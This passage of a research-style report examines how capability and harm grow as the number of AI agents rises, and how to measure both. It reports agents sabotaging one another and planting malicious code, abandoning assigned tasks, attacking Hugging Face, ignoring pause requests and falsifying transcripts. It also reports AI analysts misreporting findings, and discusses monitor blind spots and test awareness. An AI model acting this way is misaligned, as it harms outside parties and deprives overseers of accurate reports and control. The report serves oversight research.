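In at least one test, pricing software colluded less as the number of sellers grew, though collusion was still substantial with four. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices. Two programs captured 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought, three captured 64%, and four captured 56%. These programs were far simpler than language models and couldn't talk to each other, so the decline may be different for current agents.

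Language models don't always keep cooperating. Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. The agents all defected at the same time, even though they could communicate.

The theory may apply less to groups like the one that attacked Hugging Face. It assumes that each member will betray the group when doing so benefits that member, but METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Many agents lowered their own chance of success to help.

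A larger group also has more members that might report it. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of alerting a human, there would have been a 95% chance that at least one did. None did, so probably either the chance per agent was lower or the agents' decisions were too similar for their number to offer much protection.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. It ran this 120 times for each model, for four hours each. The agents didn't know about each other at first, but they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they retaliated. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work.

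Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Better models may therefore remove most of this problem, but Anthropic cautions that the ability to make peace didn't improve steadily with general capability.

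A truce between agents also may not be what their users want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest program. The losers then gave up their assigned task, though no person had decided that they should. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but were likely to favour Rust.

Every run had three agents, which form three pairs, so the results can't show whether conflict would grow with the number of agents or the number of pairs. If each agent has its own small chance of refusing a truce, a 98% success rate with three agents implies 82% with 30. If each pair has its own chance of falling out, the success rate with 30 agents, which form 435 pairs, would be only 5%. Even one set of runs with six agents would help distinguish these possibilities.

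### Whether harmful groups face diminishing returns

A group of agents attacking a company has to coordinate, duplicates effort and waits for steps that can't be divided, just like a group building software. Harmful work might therefore have the same diminishing returns as useful work, in which case adding agents would increase risk no more than it increases usefulness.

This argument is convincing for a single hard target. In roughly five days, about 1,200 agents on the board failed to find a general way to fool the scorer. Many stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine, so they might have got further with more time. But they also had problems common in large teams. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and the list of messages grew so long that some set up separate mailboxes.

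A large group of agents is also harder to hide. On July 4, a week before the attack, agents used a shared software service so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI investigated and rebuilt the service as a result, and the rebuild happened to erase the board that agents were using at the time.

The argument is weaker when there are many easy targets. If each agent defrauds a different person, the tenth fraud does as much harm as the first. Victims may eventually run low, but until then harm grows in proportion to N, not superlinearly, so β is about 1. α may also be about 1 in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, but most measured values of α are lower.

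A user who wants the best possible design gains little from the hundredth attempt, but an attacker who wants to break into any one of a thousand companies needs only one success. While success is unlikely, the chance of at least one success grows almost in proportion to the number of independent attempts, and faster if agents share discoveries. Some useful tasks, such as solving the Navier–Stokes problem, also need only one success. The growth rate depends on the type of task rather than on whether it is harmful, so a fair comparison would use similar tasks for both exponents.

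A modest gain in speed can cause a sudden jump in harm if it lets attackers finish before defenders respond. Suppose an attack would take one agent 30 days, and the defenders stop any attack after two days. To succeed, a group has to be 15 times as fast as one agent. With a parallelisation parameter λ of 0.6, this takes 15^(1/0.6), or about 91 agents. A group of 100 would therefore succeed where a group of 80 would fail, although it is only 14% faster. Real response times vary, which would make the jump less abrupt.

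On July 11, the agents went from the first weakness in Hugging Face's systems to broad access in about a day. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13, roughly two days after that first weakness. With a λ of 0.5 to 0.7, a group a tenth as large would have needed three to five days to get as far, so Hugging Face might have stopped it before it gained broad access. This estimate is rough because the values of λ come from other kinds of work, and a few discoveries mattered a great deal in this attack.

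The number of agents made less difference to OpenAI's own response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On June 27, for example, staff traced an alert to agents using an earlier message board but advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI detected the later activity only on July 19, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, a delay that would also have given a much smaller and slower group enough time.

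## Human oversight when agents multiply

A developer can start a thousand extra agents in minutes, but hiring and training one more person to check their work takes weeks or months. Unless the staff grows too, oversight coverage (the share of agents' actions that a person or a trusted check examines) falls as the number of agents, N, rises. Each agent then becomes riskier even if it behaves as before, because reviewers catch less of the harm it starts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures including oversight that saturates before people can intervene.

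### A staff that can review 100 items a day

Suppose a relocation firm uses AI agents to search for flats. Each agent writes one letter a day to a landlord, and 1% of the letters are harmful, for instance because they promise a deposit to a fraudster. The firm's staff can read 100 letters a day and stop every harmful one they read. With 50 agents, they read everything. With 1,000 agents, 900 of the 1,000 daily letters go out unread, and about nine of those are harmful.

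If the staff can read K letters and a share h of all N letters is harmful, the expected number of unseen harmful letters is h × (N − K) when N is greater than K, and zero otherwise. When N is greater than K, the risk exponent β is N/(N − K).

| Agents | Share of letters read | Unseen harmful letters per day | β at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0 | – |
| 110 | 91% | 0.1 | 11 |
| 200 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
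| 1,000 | 10% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99 | 1.01 |

Going from 110 agents to 200 multiplies unseen harm by ten, because the staff read only 100 letters and the number left unread rises from 10 to 100. The relative increase is this large because few letters go unread just past the limit. At 10,000 agents, the 100 letters the staff read are only 1% of the total, so unseen harm grows almost in proportion to N.

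The very high exponents are less alarming than they look because unseen harm starts near zero and can never exceed what it would be with no reviewers. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help much in a large system. With 1,000 agents, doubling the staff's capacity to 200 letters reduces unseen harm only from nine letters a day to eight. To keep β at 1, the firm would have to hire in proportion to N.

The staff could also skim every letter instead of skipping most of them. If their chance of catching a harmful letter is proportional to the time they spend reading it, the same number of harmful letters will get through, but the firm can report that it reviews every letter.

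In practice, harm is rarely spread evenly across agents' actions. If only one letter in 20 can commit the family's money, and the staff can tell which ones, 100 reviews a day are enough for 2,000 agents.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens to reviewers comes from software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the last month, the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. (The researchers attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46-fold, to the use of AI itself.)

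Pull request volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Reviewers skipped some pull requests and skimmed others. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of a much larger total.

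If those percentages cover the same months as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, in proportion to output raised to the power 1.9. The model predicts this exponent for a company not far beyond its reviewers' capacity.

But the harm the model predicts didn't show up. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The researchers estimate that by April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold, which means reverts grew as pull requests raised to the power of about 0.6. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

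Automated review, which rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, may have caught faults that human reviewers no longer did. Or human review may not have been catching many of these faults before. He and colleagues read the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, and that the company may have used AI for safer changes. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting the change. Still, anyone who claims that less human review leads directly to more harm has to explain the flat revert rates.

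Evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged open-source pull requests by people working with AI got no review or comment from anyone else, though some small projects may have had no other reviewers. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those from people, which suggests reviewers were still paying attention.

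*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that were active throughout. AI-assisted pull requests in general had a review rate about 8 percentage points below the rest, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. That suggests a few very prolific contributors caused it, so the volume per person may matter more than whether AI wrote the code.

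### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic's own agents do far more than people could read. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month, or nearly 400 a second. If a person needed ten seconds to check each one, the company would need almost 4,000 people on duty at all times.

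Instead, an automated monitor screens every action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one to two transcripts per thousand, so the total must be 50 to 100 million a week. A person sees about one in a million of them, or fewer, through this process.

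People see more than that, because Anthropic's employees also supervise the agents they work with. Fifty cases a week may be enough if serious problems are rare enough. But if one transcript in 100,000 contained serious harm, there would be 500 to 1,000 such transcripts a week, and people would see at most a tenth of them through this process. We can't tell from the number of escalations how rare serious problems are.

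### What it took to reconstruct one incident

Reviewing agents after something has gone wrong is hard too. For METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, three investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts, many several million tokens long.

Suppose the transcripts averaged two million tokens each, or about 1.5 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 65 years of working days to read them all. AI analysts running at the highest rate OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, could process the same amount in under seven minutes. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing on such analysts and say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without them.

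Processing the records was easier than understanding them. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Mint Research's summary of the investigation also describes the analysts as overconfident. They wrote over a thousand pages, often burying the important findings, and the investigators could check only some of it. METR expects that errors remain. It says that better instructions helped somewhat, but that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

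Incomplete records caused a separate problem. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI could trace only about a quarter of the messages about the attack to agents in that set. The main coordinator's role became clear only after OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set. Understanding an exchange often requires the records of both the agent that wrote a message and the agent that acted on it. Reviewers who read a random 10% of agents' records have both sides of only about 1% of exchanges. Such a sample may therefore be good enough to estimate how often single agents fail, yet miss almost all of what agents do together.

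The records weren't fully reliable either. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, though METR found only small tests. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified entries.

This covered only what the agents did and why. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

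### Monitors that grow with the agents

AI monitors could review agents' actions in place of people. A developer who can start a thousand agents can also start a thousand monitors, so every action can still be reviewed however large the system gets. If each monitor misses a fixed share of harmful actions, undetected harm grows in proportion to the number of agents, N, so β is 1.

Suppose the relocation firm adds a monitor that correctly judges 99% of harmful letters and 99% of harmless ones. With 1,000 agents, it raises about 20 alerts a day, half of them false. The staff can easily check them all, and the number of harmful letters they miss falls from nine a day to one every ten days.

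With 10,000 agents, the monitor raises 198 alerts a day, and the staff can check only 100. If the unchecked letters go out anyway, about 50 harmful ones get through each day, compared with 99 without the monitor. So staff time still limits oversight, but at about 5,000 agents instead of 100. The firm can avoid this limit by letting the monitor block letters without asking anyone, which is how Anthropic's first monitor works. The firm's monitor then lets through only one harmful letter a day, but blocks 99 harmless ones by mistake.

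Some evidence suggests that monitors would have helped in July. According to Mint Research, OpenAI says that its monitors of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the monitors weren't running during the test. OpenAI is judging its own product after the fact, but its claim is plausible because many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after an alert in June. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, central checking also reduced how often agents left out information.

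### Mistakes that the monitor shares

The calculation for the relocation firm assumed that the monitor's mistakes were independent of the agent's. That is doubtful if both run on the same model. If the agent mistakes a fraudulent listing for a real one and writes a harmful letter, the monitor may make the same mistake and let the letter through.

Let q be the share of letters that the agent gets wrong, and suppose the monitor misjudges the same share. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the monitor misses this share of the harmful letters:

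q + ρ(1 − q)

| Correlation ρ | Harmful letters missed | Unseen per day with 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 8 |

In every row, the monitor classifies about 99% of letters correctly. A developer who tested only overall accuracy could not tell a monitor that stops nearly all harmful letters from one that stops a fifth of them.

Shared errors don't change β by themselves, since unseen harm still grows in proportion to N. But if every agent has the same kind of monitor, one blind spot can let many failures through at once, which is worse when harm grows faster than the number of failures.

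The correlations between copies of one model were often near 0.8, but they were measured on test questions that every copy had to answer. A monitor has a different task and often more information, so the correlation may be much lower. Using a monitor from another developer should also help, although models from different developers still share many errors. When an agent takes an action it has identified as forbidden, a copy of the same model may well identify the problem too.

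A monitor that recognises misbehaviour may still excuse it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that the analysts often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One analyst described how an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking title, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the submission. METR found no specific case of an analyst lying but couldn't rule it out.

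That second opinion made the account worse, so adding more monitors of the same kind isn't a reliable fix. The relocation firm would do better to have its staff read some of the letters that the monitor has passed, say 20 a day chosen at random. If the monitor misses half of the harmful letters, they should find one about every ten days, compared with about every 500 days if it misses only 1%. Within a few months, the firm would have a good idea of which monitor it has, provided that its staff can recognise the harmful letters the monitor missed.

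## How to measure both growth rates

Most of the values of α and β so far come from experiments designed for other purposes, and many are based on only two group sizes. Measuring them properly requires an experiment that varies the number of agents, N, and keeps everything else as constant as possible.

Suppose the relocation firm wants to know whether to run ten agents or a thousand. It could build a simulated housing market where it knows the best flat for each family and has hidden some fraudulent listings. It could then count, in the same runs, how many families get a good flat and how many deposits go to fraudsters, so α and β would describe the same system.

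### Setting up the runs

The firm should choose its main measure of capability before the first run. If it records ten measures and picks one afterwards, it can probably find one that supports the result it hoped for. The measure also needs room to rise. If one agent already finds good flats for 95 of 100 families, even perfect success with ten agents would give an α of only 0.02. A test that is far too hard also shows little growth. On Chen and colleagues' collaboration benchmark, the best team using GPT-6 Luna completed only one more of the 48 tasks than the single agent, so partial progress was the more informative measure.

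With an α of 0.5, going from 10 agents to 20 raises the outcome by 41%, which random variation could easily hide, while going from 10 to 1,000 raises it tenfold. It is hard to tell one type of curve from another when the largest group is less than 100 times the size of the smallest. Group sizes of 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 cover a thousandfold range, with each size roughly three times the one before.

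The model, tools, instructions and task should stay the same at every group size. If the firm gave a newer model to its larger groups, it would attribute the new model's effects to the extra agents. Yang and colleagues point out that features of a system often change together. For instance, rearranging the agents can also change what they share and who oversees them. They recommend changing one feature at a time where possible and reporting any others that changed with it.

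"The same task" can be ambiguous when the number of agents changes. *WolfSociety* (2026) simulated financial societies of different sizes in which some agents were harmful. Larger societies collapsed at a smaller share of harmful agents but a larger number of them, and a given number did less damage in a larger society. Growth would therefore seem to make a society more fragile if a researcher held the share fixed, and less fragile if they held the number fixed. The firm must likewise decide whether to hold the share or the number of fraudulent listings fixed. It should either test both or use whichever it expects in the real market.

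Researchers also have to decide what budget each group gets. There are three reasonable options, and each needs its own series of runs. In the table, a single agent gets 10 million tokens or five hours.

| What stays equal | Budget for 100 agents | False conclusion this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100,000 tokens each | Teamwork helped, when the team only spent more |
| Compute per agent | 10 million tokens each | Teams don't work, when each member had too few tokens |
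| Elapsed time | Five hours | Extra agents add nothing, when they get the same result sooner |

The comparison needs a budget limit, because without one it would largely measure differences in token use. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a system in which token use grew with the square of the number of agents. At that rate, eight agents use 64 times as many tokens as one. In the series with equal time, the firm should also let the smaller groups continue past the deadline, because smaller groups in Anthropic's tests eventually caught up with 100 agents.

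Every team should be compared with two baselines. One is a single agent with the team's whole budget, which is a billion tokens if 100 agents get 10 million each. Without it, the firm might attribute a gain to teamwork when it came from the extra tokens. The other is the same number of independent copies, with the same checker picking the best result. This baseline shows how much of the gain comes from making more attempts rather than from communication. The copies are just as useful for measuring risk, because they show how many deposits 100 agents lose when they work independently. Any losses beyond that come from the agents' interaction.

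Finally, the firm should repeat the runs with several topologies, such as all-to-all communication, one coordinator, and separate teams of ten. If results get worse only with all-to-all communication, the cause is how the agents communicate, and a thousand agents may still be a good idea.

These experiments are expensive. Running each combination of seven sizes, three series and three topologies 20 times takes 1,260 runs and about 260,000 agents, not counting the baselines. The runs with 1,000 agents account for almost 70% of those agents, so the firm could save the most by using that size in only one series and topology at first. It can't replace repeated runs by counting each agent as a separate observation, because a thousand agents who read the same message board and all pay the same fraudster amount to only one observation.

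Ideally, the firm would test the group sizes in random order, because servers and model versions may change over the weeks of testing. But Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and few permitted actions in an isolated environment and increasing both slowly, which is sensible because a thousand agents can do real damage during a test. As a compromise, the firm can test from the smallest group to the largest, then repeat some of the small groups at the end. If the repeated groups give different results than before, something other than N has changed.

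### Fitting a curve

A power law forms a straight line when both axes of a plot are logarithmic, and a logarithmic curve forms one when only the axis for N is. Real scores are noisy, though, and several curves often fit them about equally well. Suppose the share of families with a good flat, in percent, follows one of these four:

- power law: 20 × N^0.15
- logarithmic: 20 + 10 × log₁₀ N
- saturating: 60 − 40 × N^(−0.15)
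- peaked: 20 + 16 × log₁₀ N − 3 × (log₁₀ N)²

| Agents | Power law | Logarithmic | Saturating | Peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 33 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 50 | 46 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 36 |

Up to 100 agents, the four curves never differ by more than about five percentage points. On a test with 100 families, chance alone typically moves a score near 30% by almost that much, so all four would look like a good fit. But their predictions for 10,000 agents range from 36% to 80%. On the peaked curve, success is highest at about 460 agents, so a developer who tested only up to 100 agents would see only steady improvement.

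More runs at the same sizes would help distinguish the curves, but a run at 1,000 agents would help more. A good check is to leave out the largest size, fit each curve to the rest, and see which one best predicts the missing result. This also helps rule out formulas with many constants, which can fit the noise in the data and then predict badly. For any size beyond the largest one tested, the firm should report the predictions of every curve that has not been ruled out, even if the range is very wide.

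The shape of the growth curve may depend on the task and the mix of agents, so there is no good reason to assume one shape in advance. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* found that performance on some tasks rose to a peak and then fell. On logical reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B simply got worse, with accuracy down by 27% when the number of agents rose from one to eight. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found diminishing returns, but gains levelled off later when different agents were mixed.

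*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many of N agents contribute independent evidence, which could save a developer from testing every combination of team size and number of discussion rounds. One of the estimate's two constants shows whether more agents would still add evidence or whether the evidence has reached a fixed limit. But a pilot can only detect what happens at its own scale. In the message board example, the false claim began to spread widely only above 51 agents, which no curve fitted to groups of 5 to 30 would have predicted.

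### Counting incidents

Before the first run, the firm also has to define an incident and decide where one ends and the next begins. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In 2025, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list and lost more than eight hours each. The firm could count this as one invented list, four misled agents or over 32 lost hours, or as no incident at all if it counted only security breaches.

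Expected harm can grow faster than the number of incidents, so the severity of each incident matters too. The firm can measure it in money lost. The firm should also record near misses, such as a deposit that an agent tried to pay but the bank refused, because they are usually more common than incidents and so easier to measure.

An incident count has to be divided by something to give a rate. The table shows hypothetical results for 200 two-hour runs. Groups of 10 agents had 4 incidents and completed 100 searches, while groups of 40 had 30 incidents and completed 150 searches.

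| Incidents | 10 agents | 40 agents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 runs | 2 | 15 | 7.5 times |
| Per 1,000 agent-hours | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 times |
| Per 100 completed searches | 4 | 20 | 5 times |

The rate per run matters to someone deciding how many agents to launch. The rate per agent-hour shows whether each agent has become more dangerous. If all runs last equally long, its exponent is β − 1, so it stays constant when risk grows linearly. The same system can therefore look more dangerous in the first row than in the second, although both rates are correct. The rate per completed search shows how much risk the firm accepts for each result.

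*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) plots safety violations against the number of actions agents took, which provides another denominator. It reports substantially more violations in multi-agent systems, mostly in how agents passed on information and used resources. If those systems also took more actions, part of the increase comes from having more opportunities to break a rule.

The firm should count every incident in a run. The share of runs with at least one incident can't exceed 1, so it hides further growth in large groups. If the firm has recorded only this share, P, and incidents occur independently, the average number of incidents per run is −ln(1 − P). For example, a share of 95% implies about three incidents per run. The formula doesn't work when P is 1.

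### How precisely 34 incidents determine β

The four incidents with 10 agents and 30 with 40 agents give an estimate of

β = ln(30/4) / ln(40/10) = 1.45

This looks like superlinear risk, but four is a very small number. A count of x independent incidents typically varies by about √x, which is a fraction 1/√x of the count. The standard error of β combines this variation for both group sizes:

√(1/4 + 1/30) / ln(40/10) = 0.38

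The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or roughly 0.7 to 2.2. An exact calculation, which is better for such small counts, gives 0.7 to 2.4. Risk might therefore be growing in proportion to N or to N², and we can't tell which from this experiment. At 1,000 agents, 25 times the larger size tested, the risks predicted by the two growth rates differ by a factor of 25.

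Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small groups, which had only four incidents. Three times as many runs at the same rates would produce 12 incidents in the small groups and 90 in the large ones, and would shrink the interval to between 1.02 and 1.89. That would narrowly exclude both linear and quadratic growth, but it would require 30,000 agents.

Comparing sizes that are further apart works better. If β is 1.45, a run with 1,000 agents would have about 16 incidents. Twenty such runs, together with the original 200 runs of 10 agents, would give an interval of about 1.24 to 1.67 and take only 22,000 agents. But this assumes that one power law holds from 10 to 1,000 agents. If errors start to spread at some size in between, the result is an average of two very different growth rates, so the firm still needs a few runs at intermediate sizes.

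These intervals also assume that incidents occur independently. If one false listing makes ten agents lose their deposits, the ten losses provide little more information than one. If such clusters tripled the variance of the counts, the original interval would widen to 0.15–2.76. The firm can allow for this by calculating the uncertainty from the variation between whole runs. Clusters are also one of the main reasons to expect a high β, so the most worrying systems are probably the hardest to measure.

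Counting near misses can narrow the interval. If there were 80 near misses with 10 agents and 600 with 40, the estimate would again be 1.45, but with an interval of 1.3 to 1.6. This is the β of near misses, which equals the β of incidents only if the same share of near misses turns into incidents at every group size. When reviewers can't keep up with a larger group, that share rises, and the near-miss estimate is too low to show how fast harm grows.

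Another option is to cause the first error on purpose. Reid and colleagues suggest injecting faults, such as corrupted results or contradictory messages, and measuring whether the system contains them, amplifies them or recovers. The firm could post one false listing in each of 200 runs and count how many agents it misleads, which would give 200 measurements of spread instead of a handful. β is the sum of two exponents, one for how often errors start and one for how far they spread. If errors start in proportion to N and each misleads a number of agents that grows as N^0.45, β is 1 + 0.45 = 1.45.

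### When nothing goes wrong

Many tests will end without an incident, so they give no ratio from which to calculate β. They still put an upper limit on the risk. If the chance of an incident in one run is p, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so by what statisticians call the rule of three, n runs without an incident rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

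After 200 clean runs, the firm can say only that incidents occur in less than about 1.5% of runs. It could still have about 150 incidents in 10,000 runs. To show that fewer than one run in 10,000 goes wrong, it would need 30,000 clean runs.

Runs without incidents in small groups are even weaker evidence about large ones. Suppose 300 runs with 10 agents produce no incidents. The true rate could still be as high as 1% per run. With 1,000 agents, that upper limit becomes one incident per run if β is 1 and 100 per run if β is 2, so the small runs may put no useful limit on the risk in the larger group.

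### What even a good experiment misses

Rare disasters can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose 2% of runs lose a $1,000 deposit, which costs the firm an average of $20 per run. Suppose also that one run in 10,000 leaks every client's bank details and costs $10 million, which adds an average of $1,000 per run. An experiment with 600 runs has a 94% chance of having no leaks, in which case it would miss 98% of the expected harm. Its measured β would then describe only lost deposits. To estimate β for leaks, the firm would have to study the steps that lead to them, for example by measuring how often an agent gains access to bank details it shouldn't have.

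Agents may also behave differently if they realise that they are in a test, which could distort β itself. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of noticing that the housing market is fake, and any agent that notices tells the others. A group of 10 would find out in about 10% of runs, and a group of 1,000 in practically all of them. If agents behave better when they know, large groups would look safer in the test than they are in real use, and the measured β would be too low. This is speculative, and the effect could go the other way. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected a scorer to check their work. The firm could at least search the agents' reasoning for signs that they suspected a test, and see whether those signs become more common as N grows.

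In the real market, the firm's agents will also meet agents that it doesn't control. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may think it governs every agent in its system when a customer or supplier is also using one. *Worse Together* (2026) studied teams in which each user has a separate agent, and found that their interactions can make the group's results worse. Agents that serve different people may have competing goals, so a test in which all agents work for the firm would miss conflicts between them. It would also undercount N, which should include other parties' agents.

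Yang and colleagues note that the number of agents, N, can change during a run in open systems, or systems whose agents can start further agents. A run that starts with 10 agents and ends with 200 has no single N, so agent-hours are a better measure of its size.

An estimate of β also goes out of date when a new model arrives. Anthropic's older models had increasing trouble merging their code as groups grew, while its newer ones mostly didn't. A developer should rerun the smallest and largest groups for every release, but doesn't have to repeat the whole experiment. If the ratio between the two groups' results has changed, β has changed too.

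### What developers and governments do now

Anthropic publishes capability results by number of agents, for up to 100 agents on web research and software tasks. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI's published multi-agent data on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. Results on harm by group size seem to be much rarer. Anthropic's game-building experiment comes close because it measured how often agents' work failed to fit together in groups of 10 to 80. *WolfSociety* varied the population and measured the damage, but in a simulated economy with simplified roles and 30-day episodes.

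Safety frameworks mostly deal with what one model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for a model's capabilities but not for the number of copies running at once. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of single agents can't predict collusion or cascading failures, so these tests can't fill the gap.

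Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded a framework by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2026, that sorts multi-agent systems by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may share a set of rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. For each setting, the framework lists ways a system can fail, possible controls, and who could apply them.

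The framework leaves the choice of controls to each organisation, so it doesn't require anyone to measure risk at several group sizes. This is partly because the methods don't exist yet. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation as an open problem because the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Developers therefore need many repeated runs, which can become prohibitively expensive. Existing tests use simplified simulations that differ widely from real deployments.

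What can be measured also depends on the setting. A company that controls every agent can run the experiment in this section. Companies that share a platform would have to agree to test their agents together. On the open internet, nobody can set N or even count it, so the only evidence would come from incidents, and Reid and colleagues say that data on these are scarce. Public databases mostly contain harms that made the news, and companies have reputational reasons not to disclose failures they catch internally. Even a complete list of incidents would give β only if it included the number of agents in each one, and if someone knew how many groups of that size had run without trouble.

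### Expert judgement in place of measurements

Where measurements are missing, governments and companies often turn to expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran for three rounds, from September to November 2025, and used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. One category, "multi-agent risks", covered conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses, and 109 of the experts claimed expertise in it.

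For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might do by 2030. The highest level was catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic measures, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk. Multi-agent risks weren't among the five that stayed above 10%, so their estimate lies between 5% and 10%.

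That estimate is high for a catastrophe within five years, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. Saeri and colleagues chose participants for their knowledge of AI risks, not their forecasting record, and they note that such experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, which may be the ones that worry them most. The risk categories overlap (one participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own"), so adding this estimate to the others would count some disasters twice. Finally, the survey ended about eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, which might have changed some answers.

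The main limitation for estimating growth rates is that the experts were not asked about N. A 7% chance of catastrophe is compatible with any value of β, because it depends on both how many agents the experts imagined in 2030 and how dangerous they thought each one would be. A more useful survey would ask how many incidents to expect from a specified system with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. The experts' answers would imply a value of β, and a developer could then run the system with 10 and 100 agents to see whose estimates to trust for 1,000.
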